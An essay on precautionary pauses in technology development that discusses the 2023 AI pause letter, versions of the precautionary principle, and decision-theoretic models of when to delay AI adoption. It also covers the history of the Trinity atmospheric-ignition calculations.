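# Must a technology be shown safe before it is developed? The historical precedents for a precautionary pause

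## What it means to demand confidence before development

A precautionary pause is a halt to developing a technology until there is justified confidence that its risks are acceptable. The best-known recent call for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter on artificial intelligence. The institute wrote that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. It added that this confidence must be well justified and must grow with the size of a system's potential effects. Critics reply that people built aircraft, nuclear weapons and genetically engineered organisms before anyone understood the risks, and that a rule that would have stopped them is a bad rule. The dispute is partly about history and partly about what the rule demands, since the two sides often have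 different rules in mind.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on extreme risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and if the companies could not arrange one quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that the pause covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market, and acknowledged that the wider work on governance would take longer than six months.

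Advocates of a pause also argue from precedent. Asked whether anyone had done such a thing before, the Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set rules for experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) after halting some of that work. A footnote to the letter lists other examples: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May 2023, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) reported for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the AI companies had not paused and had if anything sped up.

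### Certainty, bounded risk and no known hazard

The word "confident" leaves room for at least three standards, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

Certainty means proof that no harm will happen. Critics of precaution find this standard the easiest to attack. In *More sorry than safe*, O'Neill (2004) interviewed the pathologist Colin Berry, who said that if everything had to be "absolutely safe, risk-free", buildings would not go up and planes would never leave the ground. His objection is right against a demand for certainty, because no test programme, however long, can show that a machine will never fail.

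Under the less demanding standard of bounded risk, the developer must have good reason to believe, before taking a given step, that the risk of that step is below a stated level. Prior confidence in this sense is a justified belief that can still turn out to be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how toxicologists work this way. To estimate an acceptable dose for humans, they take an exposure that animals tolerated in experiments and divide it, usually by 100, to allow for uncertainty about how the animal results apply to people. This gives a cautious limit but does not prove that nobody will ever fall ill.

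The weakest standard, no known hazard, allows development unless somebody has identified a specific danger. A technology can therefore meet it simply because nobody has studied the risks. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, gives American chemicals law as an example. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a substance, and companies had no routine duty to assess the risk themselves. As a result, nobody had basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as cookware, toys and food packaging, and these chemicals met the standard for lack of testing. An ordinary prescription drug would fail it, because doctors know many of the drug's hazards, some of them down to a rough frequency. They still prescribe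 the drug because its risk is small enough to meet a different standard, bounded risk.

Aguirre in effect accuses the AI companies of following the weakest standard. On this account, even the careful ones experiment until the experiments become clearly dangerous, and only then consider stopping.

The timing of the demand also matters. A technology typically passes through research, a first test, small-scale use, sale or release, and mass use, and someone can ask for confidence before any of these stages. Asking for it before sale is routine. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration, but by then it has already made the drug and given it to volunteers. Under the letter's proposal, developers would need confidence much earlier, before they train the system, when there is nothing yet to test. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of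 AI systems passing the Turing test*, defends the letter by pointing to the rules that societies have made for chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars. These rules mostly govern things already built and tried out, so the comparison supports the letter's standard of confidence better than its timing. The same standard is harder to meet early on because there is less evidence. Demanding confidence that early makes most sense where the first test could itself do the damage, or where nobody expects to be able to stop between the first test and mass use.

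Advocates of a pause mostly do not demand certainty. The Future of Life Institute asked for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a high standard of proof from criminal law that still falls short of certainty. A footnote to the phrase cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Reasonable doubt concerns how strong the evidence must be, whereas unreasonable risk concerns how much danger is tolerable. A bounded-risk standard must specify both, and the institute quantified neither. It also asked for confidence that the effects would be positive, which is a demand for benefits as well as safety.

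Bengio comes closer to the language of certainty, writing that no one can be "absolutely certain" that people could not put such powerful tools to catastrophic use. Taken alone, that would be a complaint against almost any powerful technology. But Bengio goes on to say that society should consider all risks according to their size and estimated probability, and asks for a certain slowdown, not for an end to AI development. This is bounded risk again, without the bound. (Proposals from 2025 and 2026 set other conditions for going ahead.)

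Some campaigners, mostly environmental ones, do demand something like certainty. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), from the board of the American conservation group Sierra Club, requires the proponent of a potentially threatening activity to prove its "harmlessness". A 1995 declaration from a European conference on the seas went further, treating even a small amount of doubt about safety as reason to stop if the worst case is serious enough. The critics are therefore describing a real position, though they may also attribute it to people who are asking for something else.

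### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

Both texts are versions of the precautionary principle, which Bengio also invokes by name in explaining the decision to sign. The principle is a family of rules, usually traced to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the 1970s. By 2003, at least fourteen international documents included some version of it. It was a response to a series of cases in which regulators waited for proof of harm and got it too late. Asbestos is the standard example. For years, regulators treated the lack of a proven link with lung disease as a reason to do nothing.

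The weak form of precaution appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off measures against environmental degradation. This applies only where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible and the measures are cost-effective, and it does not require anyone to act. The burden of proof also stays with the regulator. Anyone who wants to restrict something must still make a case for doing so, but the case no longer has to include a settled account of cause and effect.

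The strong form of the precautionary principle does move the burden of proof. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and published the statement they agreed on in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They wrote that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, people should take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established scientifically, and that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The statement does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost.

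How strong this demand is depends on what the proponent has to prove. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the most influential critique, that "everything depends" on it. The Wingspread statement doesn't specify what must be proved, although the network's commentary says that those responsible for an activity must "vouch for its harmlessness". Sachs, who defends the strong form, reads the burden as a duty to show that the risk is acceptable. A statute could require the proponent to prove that there is "no substantial risk", that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the activity will meet safety standards set in advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that the proponent must prove safety with absolute certainty; the proof has to reach a threshold, but where to set that threshold is an open question.

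The burden of proof also affects how much is learned about a technology's risks. A company that must show reasonable safety before it may sell has a reason to run the tests, while one that may sell until others prove harm has a reason not to investigate. This is perhaps the most practical argument for the strong form, and it holds whatever the threshold is.

The law professor Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, sorts the versions of the precautionary principle by what they require. The mildest is only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. Another requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, and a third requires the best available technology. The most demanding prohibits any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its proponents can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". A precautionary pause of the kind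 the AI letter proposes is closest to this last version, which still sets a limit on acceptable risk, though a vague one.

### Sunstein's objection and the restricted principle

Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism that is useful against people who demand proof of harm before they will act. He objects to a principle under which any possible danger to people or the environment calls for regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. His objection is that such a principle gives no direction at all, whereas the usual objection is that it would be ruinously expensive. Regulation carries possible risks of its own, since it can deprive people of something that would have protected them or push them towards a substitute that is also dangerous. A principle that forbids every step with a possible risk therefore forbids both regulating and doing nothing.

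One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The old limit was 50 parts per billion, which in the worst case might have been causing over a hundred deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close some local water systems and lead people to dig private wells with worse contamination, so the stricter limit could expose them to more arsenic. The same problem arises with nuclear power, since a country that gives it up may burn more coal. It also arises with medicines, where long testing protects some patients from a bad drug but deprives others of a good one. Sunstein argues that people think the precautionary principle gives guidance only because they look at one of the risks and overlook the rest.

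Sunstein's objection seems hard to answer if the principle is the one he describes, but the usual reply is that few people hold that principle. Sachs changes the Wingspread wording to require that the threat be serious, and points out that the default response can be a warning label or a restriction on use as well as a ban. Other defenders, surveyed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. If the principle applies only to catastrophic or irreversible harm, meaning damage that no later knowledge or spending can undo, most of the everyday conflicts disappear.

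The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has given this restriction its best-known form. He starts from maximin, the rule that one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule, maximin is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore allows it only under four conditions that he takes from John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes; the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees; the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes; and those outcomes are realistic threats. Sunstein (2006) accepts something similar in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues for precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible,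 partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and partly because politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

So the distance between Sunstein and the defenders is smaller than the titles of their articles suggest. But the restricted principle has two weak points that matter for AI. It gives a clear answer only if waiting does not threaten a catastrophe as well. The philosopher Daniel Steel makes this a formal requirement: a version of the principle must not recommend against the very precaution that it recommends. Someone who thinks that a pause would hand the lead to a reckless competitor, or that advanced AI would prevent some other disaster, will say that an AI pause fails this test. (Such a person will probably also deny Gardiner's condition that gains above the minimum matter little.)

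Limiting the kind of harm also fails to settle how much confidence is enough. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a version that rules out any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some floor. Applied to catastrophe, that rule brings back the demand for certainty, since hardly any ambitious technology can be proved to have zero probability of disaster. To avoid Berry's objection, an advocate has to name a probability that is low enough, or at least say what evidence would be enough.

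### The argument from history

The historical objection is older than the debate over AI. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, an attack on the precautionary principle, runs from fire and the wheel to the car, the aeroplane and the splitting of the atom, and observes that almost every invention has had unforeseen and often harmful consequences. If people avoided everything that might conceivably cause harm, hardly any action would be justified. Critics usually put the point in a sentence or two like this. Spelled out, it has several premises:

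1. The developers of major technologies built them, and often spread them widely, before anyone understood the risks.
2. They had no practical way of understanding the risks beforehand.
3. Going ahead was better than waiting would have been.
4. Therefore it is unreasonable to demand confidence in safety before people develop a new technology.

The first premise is descriptive and proves very little on its own. People have done many reckless things, and asbestos fits the premise as well as the aeroplane does. The argument also needs at least one of the other two premises.

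The premise about practical means is that safety knowledge came from building and operating the technology, and that study without the technology would not have supplied it. If this is true of a technology, demanding confidence before development was in effect a permanent ban. Such a ban is a loss only if the technology was worth having, so the argument also needs a judgement of value. That judgement should compare developing the technology when it was developed with waiting, and count what people would have lost in the meantime. Even if the world is better off with aircraft than without them, it might have been better off still if they had arrived five years later and crashed less.

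The phrase "understood the risks" is also ambiguous. If it means being certain about the risks, the claim that developers lacked this understanding is true of every technology, and it does not answer someone who asks only for bounded risk. If it means having a justified limit on the danger, the claim is more interesting and could well be false in particular cases. The answer may also differ between stages of development. The first powered flights endangered a pilot and perhaps a few bystanders, and nobody needed to know then how safe an airliner full of passengers would be.

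Finally, the inference assumes that the new technology resembles the old ones in the relevant ways, above all in whether people survive their mistakes and can correct them. Advocates of a pause need a similar assumption when they cite Asilomar. One successful pause refutes the claim that pauses never happen, but it does not show that pausing was wise or that it would work for AI.

We can test each claim separately against the historical cases, because confidence in safety came from different sources. Before the first nuclear explosion and the largest particle colliders, physicists had to rely on calculation. Biologists working with recombinant DNA could experiment behind barriers. Aircraft designers learned a great deal from crashes, and drug regulators came to require trials before sale. In each case, we can ask what the developers knew at a given stage, whether they could have learned more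 without going on to the next, and what they would have lost by waiting.

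## What decision theory says about when to wait

Anyone who claims that going ahead was better than waiting is comparing two gambles. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, makes that comparison explicit and shows when waiting has no value.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out the basic case for waiting in the 1970s, when they were studying the development of wild land. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide later, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the valley. If the government waits, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds now and people turn out to care a great deal about the valley, it can't bring the valley back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the freedom to decide later has value in itself, which they called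 quasi-option value. Anyone weighing an irreversible project should count the loss of that freedom against it, so uncertainty about what the land will be worth is a reason to develop it more slowly. Henry published a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the irreversibility effect.

Arrow and Fisher began by criticizing studies of pollution, which tended to treat uncertain damage as certain. An analyst who does this replaces the range of possible losses with the average loss and asks whether the project is better than doing nothing, which leaves out the option of learning more first. Learning more first can be the best choice even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because it lets people keep the gain if the project is harmless and avoid the loss if it isn't.

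Waiting has this value only under certain conditions. The harm must be hard to undo, since otherwise people could start and later stop. Useful knowledge must arrive during the wait, and people must be ready to act on it. The project must also still be available afterwards, which is easier to assume for a valley than for a technology that rivals are building too. Even then, people go without the benefits while they wait. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this argument assigns no burden of proof, and it counts a wait as a mistake if it lasts too long or yields too little knowledge.

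### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argues that "trial and error" is usually a better way to manage risk than "trial without error". Trial without error means keeping a technology out of use until somebody has solved the problems it will create, a rule Wildavsky attributes to David Pearce. Trial and error means accepting small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones. Wildavsky doubted that people learn much about safety by holding back, and thought they become safer by learning from their errors how to recover.

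The website Contemporary Thinkers summarises two of Wildavsky's supporting arguments. The first is that most improvements in medicine, public health and manufacturing came from trial and error, so a regulation that makes today's safest practice compulsory prevents anyone from finding a safer one. The second is that a ban can push people towards a less familiar substitute, a problem Sunstein also raises.

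Wildavsky didn't favor trial and error for everything, and agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance. This exception matters because trial and error works only if the errors are small enough for people to survive them, trace the cause and change course.

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), described a problem for both approaches. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, businesses and users have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. This counts against relying on advance study, which requires foresight that people lack at the start. It also counts against Wildavsky, because learning from an error is of little practical use if nobody can act on the lesson. Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring technologies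 that stay easy to correct. *Radical Optionality*, a work on governing advanced AI, argues that governments now face the same dilemma and that the speed of AI makes it worse. Earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use, whereas AI capabilities advance over months.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 a year until a fixed date 20 years away. There is a 10% chance that it hides a hazard, in which case using it causes an irreversible loss of 1,000 and brings no benefit. People can start now, study the technology for two years without using it, or run a small trial for one year. The study and the trial produce no benefit and never raise a false alarm. If the hazard is real, each has an 80% chance of revealing it, but the trial also causes a loss of 50. People abandon the technology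 if they find the hazard.

| Plan | Result if safe (90%) | Average result if hazardous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 20 × 10 = 200 | −1,000 | 180 − 100 = **80** |
| Study for two years, 80% detection | 18 × 10 = 180 | 20% × −1,000 = −200 | 162 − 20 = **142** |
| Wait two years and learn nothing | 18 × 10 = 180 | −1,000 | 162 − 100 = **62** |
| One-year trial, harm contained | 19 × 10 = 190 | −50 + 20% × −1,000 = −250 | 171 − 25 = **146** |
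| One-year trial, containment fails | 19 × 10 = 190 | −1,000 | 171 − 100 = **71** |

Starting now is worth 80, which beats never starting, so a simple comparison of benefits with risks that ignored the option to wait would favor starting now. The two-year study is worth 142, because it gives up 18 in expected benefit but removes four-fifths of an expected loss of 100. If people learn nothing from the wait, they give up the same 18 and still face the full risk. The break-even detection rate *d* solves 162 − 100(1 − *d*) = 80, which gives 18%. Each year of waiting gives up 9 in expected benefit (a 90% chance of 10), and each percentage point of detection is worth 1, so a year of study is worthwhile if it raises the detection rate by at least nine points.

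Waiting can also lead people to develop a technology they would otherwise reject. If the chance of a hazard is 20%, starting now is worth 160 − 200 = −40, but the two-year study is worth 144 − 40 = 104. False alarms make waiting less valuable. At the original 10% chance of a hazard, starting now becomes the better plan if the study would give a false alarm for a safe technology more than about 38% of the time.

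The trial comes out slightly ahead of the study because it takes a year less, which is Wildavsky's point. But the trial is worth 146 only if barriers keep the harm from an error small while people learn. If the barriers fail, the trial causes the full loss of 1,000 and is worth less than starting now, because people have given up a year of benefit without preventing the harm. Suppose the barriers have a chance *q* of failing when the hazard is real. The trial is then worth 146 − 75*q*, which falls below the study's 142 once *q* is above about 5%, so a fairly small doubt about containment is enough to make the study the better choice.

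### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

Recent models that apply this reasoning to AI lead to conclusions ranging from a rollout over decades to a launch as soon as possible, mostly because their assumptions differ about learning and about what is lost by delaying.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning it turns out to have very harmful uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Society learns by waiting. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as nothing happens. A planner maximizing output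 net of damage switches a sector to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster.

The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

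Counterintuitively, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. This is partly because damage grows with capability, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. A fast-growing technology also has most of its value in the distant future, so a delay of some years loses only a small share of it. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth should instead speed up adoption.

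Acemoglu and Lensman's most important assumption is that learning comes with time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning from early adoption to future work. A sector also loses little by waiting in their example, because the two technologies start out equally productive and the new one is only about 6% more productive after ten years in the case of slower growth. The new technology keeps improving while nobody uses it, so the model is about postponing use. A halt to development, like the one the AI letter proposed, would also stop that improvement and might stop some of the learning.

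In the model, firms bear only part of the damage they risk, so they adopt too early, and those in the sectors that could do society the most harm may even adopt first. A regulator can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### Gans on learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning and gets a different answer. In their model, evidence of harm arrives without any adoption, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans instead considers learning by use, where evidence appears only if people adopt the technology. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share adopted. The planner then chooses again in the second period.

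To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. The planner values the second period at nine-tenths of the first. Full adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period, so a planner who could learn nothing would never adopt.

If the model includes learning by use and adoption is easy to reverse, full adoption still loses 0.05 in the first period, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If AI is safe, the second period brings a full benefit, which adds 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 to the expected value. The total is about 0.54, so the planner should adopt at once to find out. If adoption is instead irreversible, full adoption loses about 0.10 overall, and the best plan is to adopt at a little under half scale, which is worth about 0.09.

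When adoption is reversible, learning by using the technology favours adopting it sooner. When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning slows down a planner who was inclined to adopt, but it can speed up one who was inclined to refuse. When the learning happens in the lab, the planner never has a reason to adopt sooner to gain information.

Gans argues that many of the harms from AI are hard to find in a laboratory. Tests before release work for drugs and buildings, where the product behaves in use much as it did in the test. The effect of AI on schools or social media depends on how people change their behaviour in response, and a test can miss that. This seems right for the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as job losses and misinformation. But Gans's model assumes that the planner is still there in the second period to correct the mistake, so it is of little use for analysing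 a disaster that nobody survives.

Even for ordinary harms, Gans doesn't recommend adopting everything at once. In the June 2024 column *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans prefers more small-scale experiments to a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This approach is similar to the one-year trial in the worked example, and it also depends on being able to contain the harm.

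### Bostrom on the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives most weight to what people lose by waiting. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers when launching superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, would serve the interests of people alive today. In Bostrom's basic model, a failed launch kills everyone and a successful one cures ageing. People now have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they would have about 1,400, assuming their death rate stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

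The answer is less extreme when people can also choose the date, because safety work lowers the risk while they wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

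or immediately, if this comes out negative. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years.

In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or about 19%. After that, another year of safety work would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, while about 2.5% of people would die of other causes that year.

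Few people would call a 19% chance of human extinction safe enough. Bostrom's figure follows from his choice to count only the welfare of people who already exist. Under that choice, the loss of all later generations makes extinction no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this, and notes that his 2003 paper, by contrast, counted future people and concluded that even very long delays can be right if they lower the risk of extinction.

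In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, readers objected to this choice, arguing among other things that existing people also want things the calculation leaves out, such as for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the stance as the whole truth, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complex view. Another reader complained that the paper gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does find that the best waits are longer if the death rate falls for other reasons, but he does not estimate how likely such a fall is.

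The results also depend on technical assumptions. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best plan is to launch immediately. If people also discount future years of life at 3% a year, the best plan is to wait 29 years, because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. If, in addition, life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the best plan is again to launch immediately.

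Bostrom's practical suggestion comes from a more elaborate version of the model, in which the pace of safety work varies. Progress is fastest once artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as humans across the board, exists but hasn't been deployed, because researchers can then study the real system. In the numerical scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause for a few months to a few years. This result depends heavily on when safety progress is assumed to happen. The rates are guesses, and if most safety knowledge came from work on earlier systems, there would be less reason to hurry to AGI. The plan also requires that an undeployed AGI can be contained, since researchers would be studying it before they knew whether it was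 safe.

A further version adds safety tests with uncertain results. The planner launches sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing, rather than picking a date in advance. Waiting for the results has the option value that Arrow and Fisher described. Bostrom points out that the tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. He also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban, in which case waiting would not have kept the option open.

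### What the models need from history

We can't determine from the mathematics which of these assumptions is true of a particular technology. We need evidence, and the record of earlier technologies provides some.

Whether people learn anything by waiting depends on what they do with the time. A moratorium is the wait worth 62, however long it lasts, if nobody does the relevant research or if people ignore what it finds.

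Another consideration is whether people could contain their errors. A technology with many accidents may still have been a good candidate for trial and error if each accident stayed small and investigators could find its cause. A record without accidents is harder to interpret, because the barriers may have worked or there may have been no hazard to contain.

To apply these models, we also need to know how much people lost by waiting, including whether they lost the benefits for good or merely got them later. In the worked example, the technology yields 10 a year, and the two-year study is better than starting now. Starting now would be better if the technology yielded more than about 44 a year and the hazard stayed the same. But in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology is also more dangerous, which favors waiting. To judge a delay, we therefore need to know whether the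 technology's dangers grew along with its benefits, as well as how valuable it turned out to be.

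## Judging danger by calculation in nuclear weapons and particle colliders

If the first test of a technology could destroy the world, nobody would survive to learn from the error and no barrier could contain the harm, so confidence in its safety would have to come beforehand, from theory and smaller-scale measurements. Physicists faced this problem before the first nuclear explosion in 1945 and before they started two large particle colliders in 2000 and 2008. Each time they calculated that the catastrophe would not happen, and it didn't. Physicists therefore understood the most extreme risk of the atomic bomb before it was built, but they missed or left aside several others.

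### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a handful of other physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, which would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Teller came into the office one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough for that, the energy might heat the neighbouring air until the whole atmosphere had burned.

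Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to Michigan, where Arthur Compton, the head of the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, was on holiday. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Compton later recalled they saw a need for further experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless they collide at very high speed. Bethe found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and identified unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, as Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus. By Bethe's account, this soon persuaded Teller, and then Oppenheimer on his return. At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski go through the problem in more detail.

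On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in the Trinity test. Nobody had yet measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that physicists could not yet rule out igniting the atmosphere. Three months later, in a letter to Enrico Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, Edward Teller wrote that the risks had been greater at the first test because physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts.

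### What the Los Alamos report calculated

The fullest surviving version of the argument is in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin dated August 1946, a year after the test. The government kept the report, usually known as LA-602, secret until the 1970s. The reasoning before the test was probably similar.

A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates for air over a wide range of temperatures. Where they lacked data, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger.

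To calculate the energy gains, they concentrated on collisions between nitrogen nuclei, since the other main constituents of air are more stable. They had no measurements of how often such collisions cause a reaction, so they assumed that every contact between two nuclei does. In an alternative version, they reduced the rate at lower energies to allow for the repulsion between the nuclei. They also assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield when two nitrogen nuclei form a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, although many reactions would release less. At first, they assumed that all this energy stays where it is released.

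Energy is lost mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the air nearby.

The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. A fire could spread only if this fell below 1. The safety factor is far above 1 at moderate temperatures, but it falls as the air gets hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. The abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes at length, calls this the "only disquieting feature" of the result.

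The margin of 1.6 was small, but there were other protections. A temperature of 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees, and a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million. The bomb would also have to heat a large volume at once, because particles from the reactions would otherwise carry their energy out of the hot region. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the necessary radius at 57 metres. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium completely and put all the energy into the air. In practice they expected at most 1% of the energy to be available. The Trinity bomb split about one kilogram, so it was too small by a factor of more than 100 million. In a very large heated volume, the X-rays would also collide with fast electrons on their way out and carry off more energy, which would raise the safety factor again.

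The three physicists thought it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but they saw a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable".

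In the early 1950s, as the hydrogen bomb neared completion, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly what the measurement was for. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability was lower than the one Teller and colleagues had assumed, so their deliberate overestimate had erred on the safe side, as intended. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory examined what it would take to start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. They found that the air could not sustain one. The oceans could do so only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and if a bomb of 20 million megatons set off the reaction.

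### Compton's three in a million

The public first heard much about all this in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. Compton told Buck that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Buck then reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had come out at more than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. (Some later accounts, including Horgan's, give the figure as one in three million.)

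Bethe rejected this account for decades. In 1976 he wrote to a physicist who had revived it, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe believed that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that Compton had never seen the detailed calculations. There is also reason to doubt the interview itself, since many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, as Ball points out in Nautilus.

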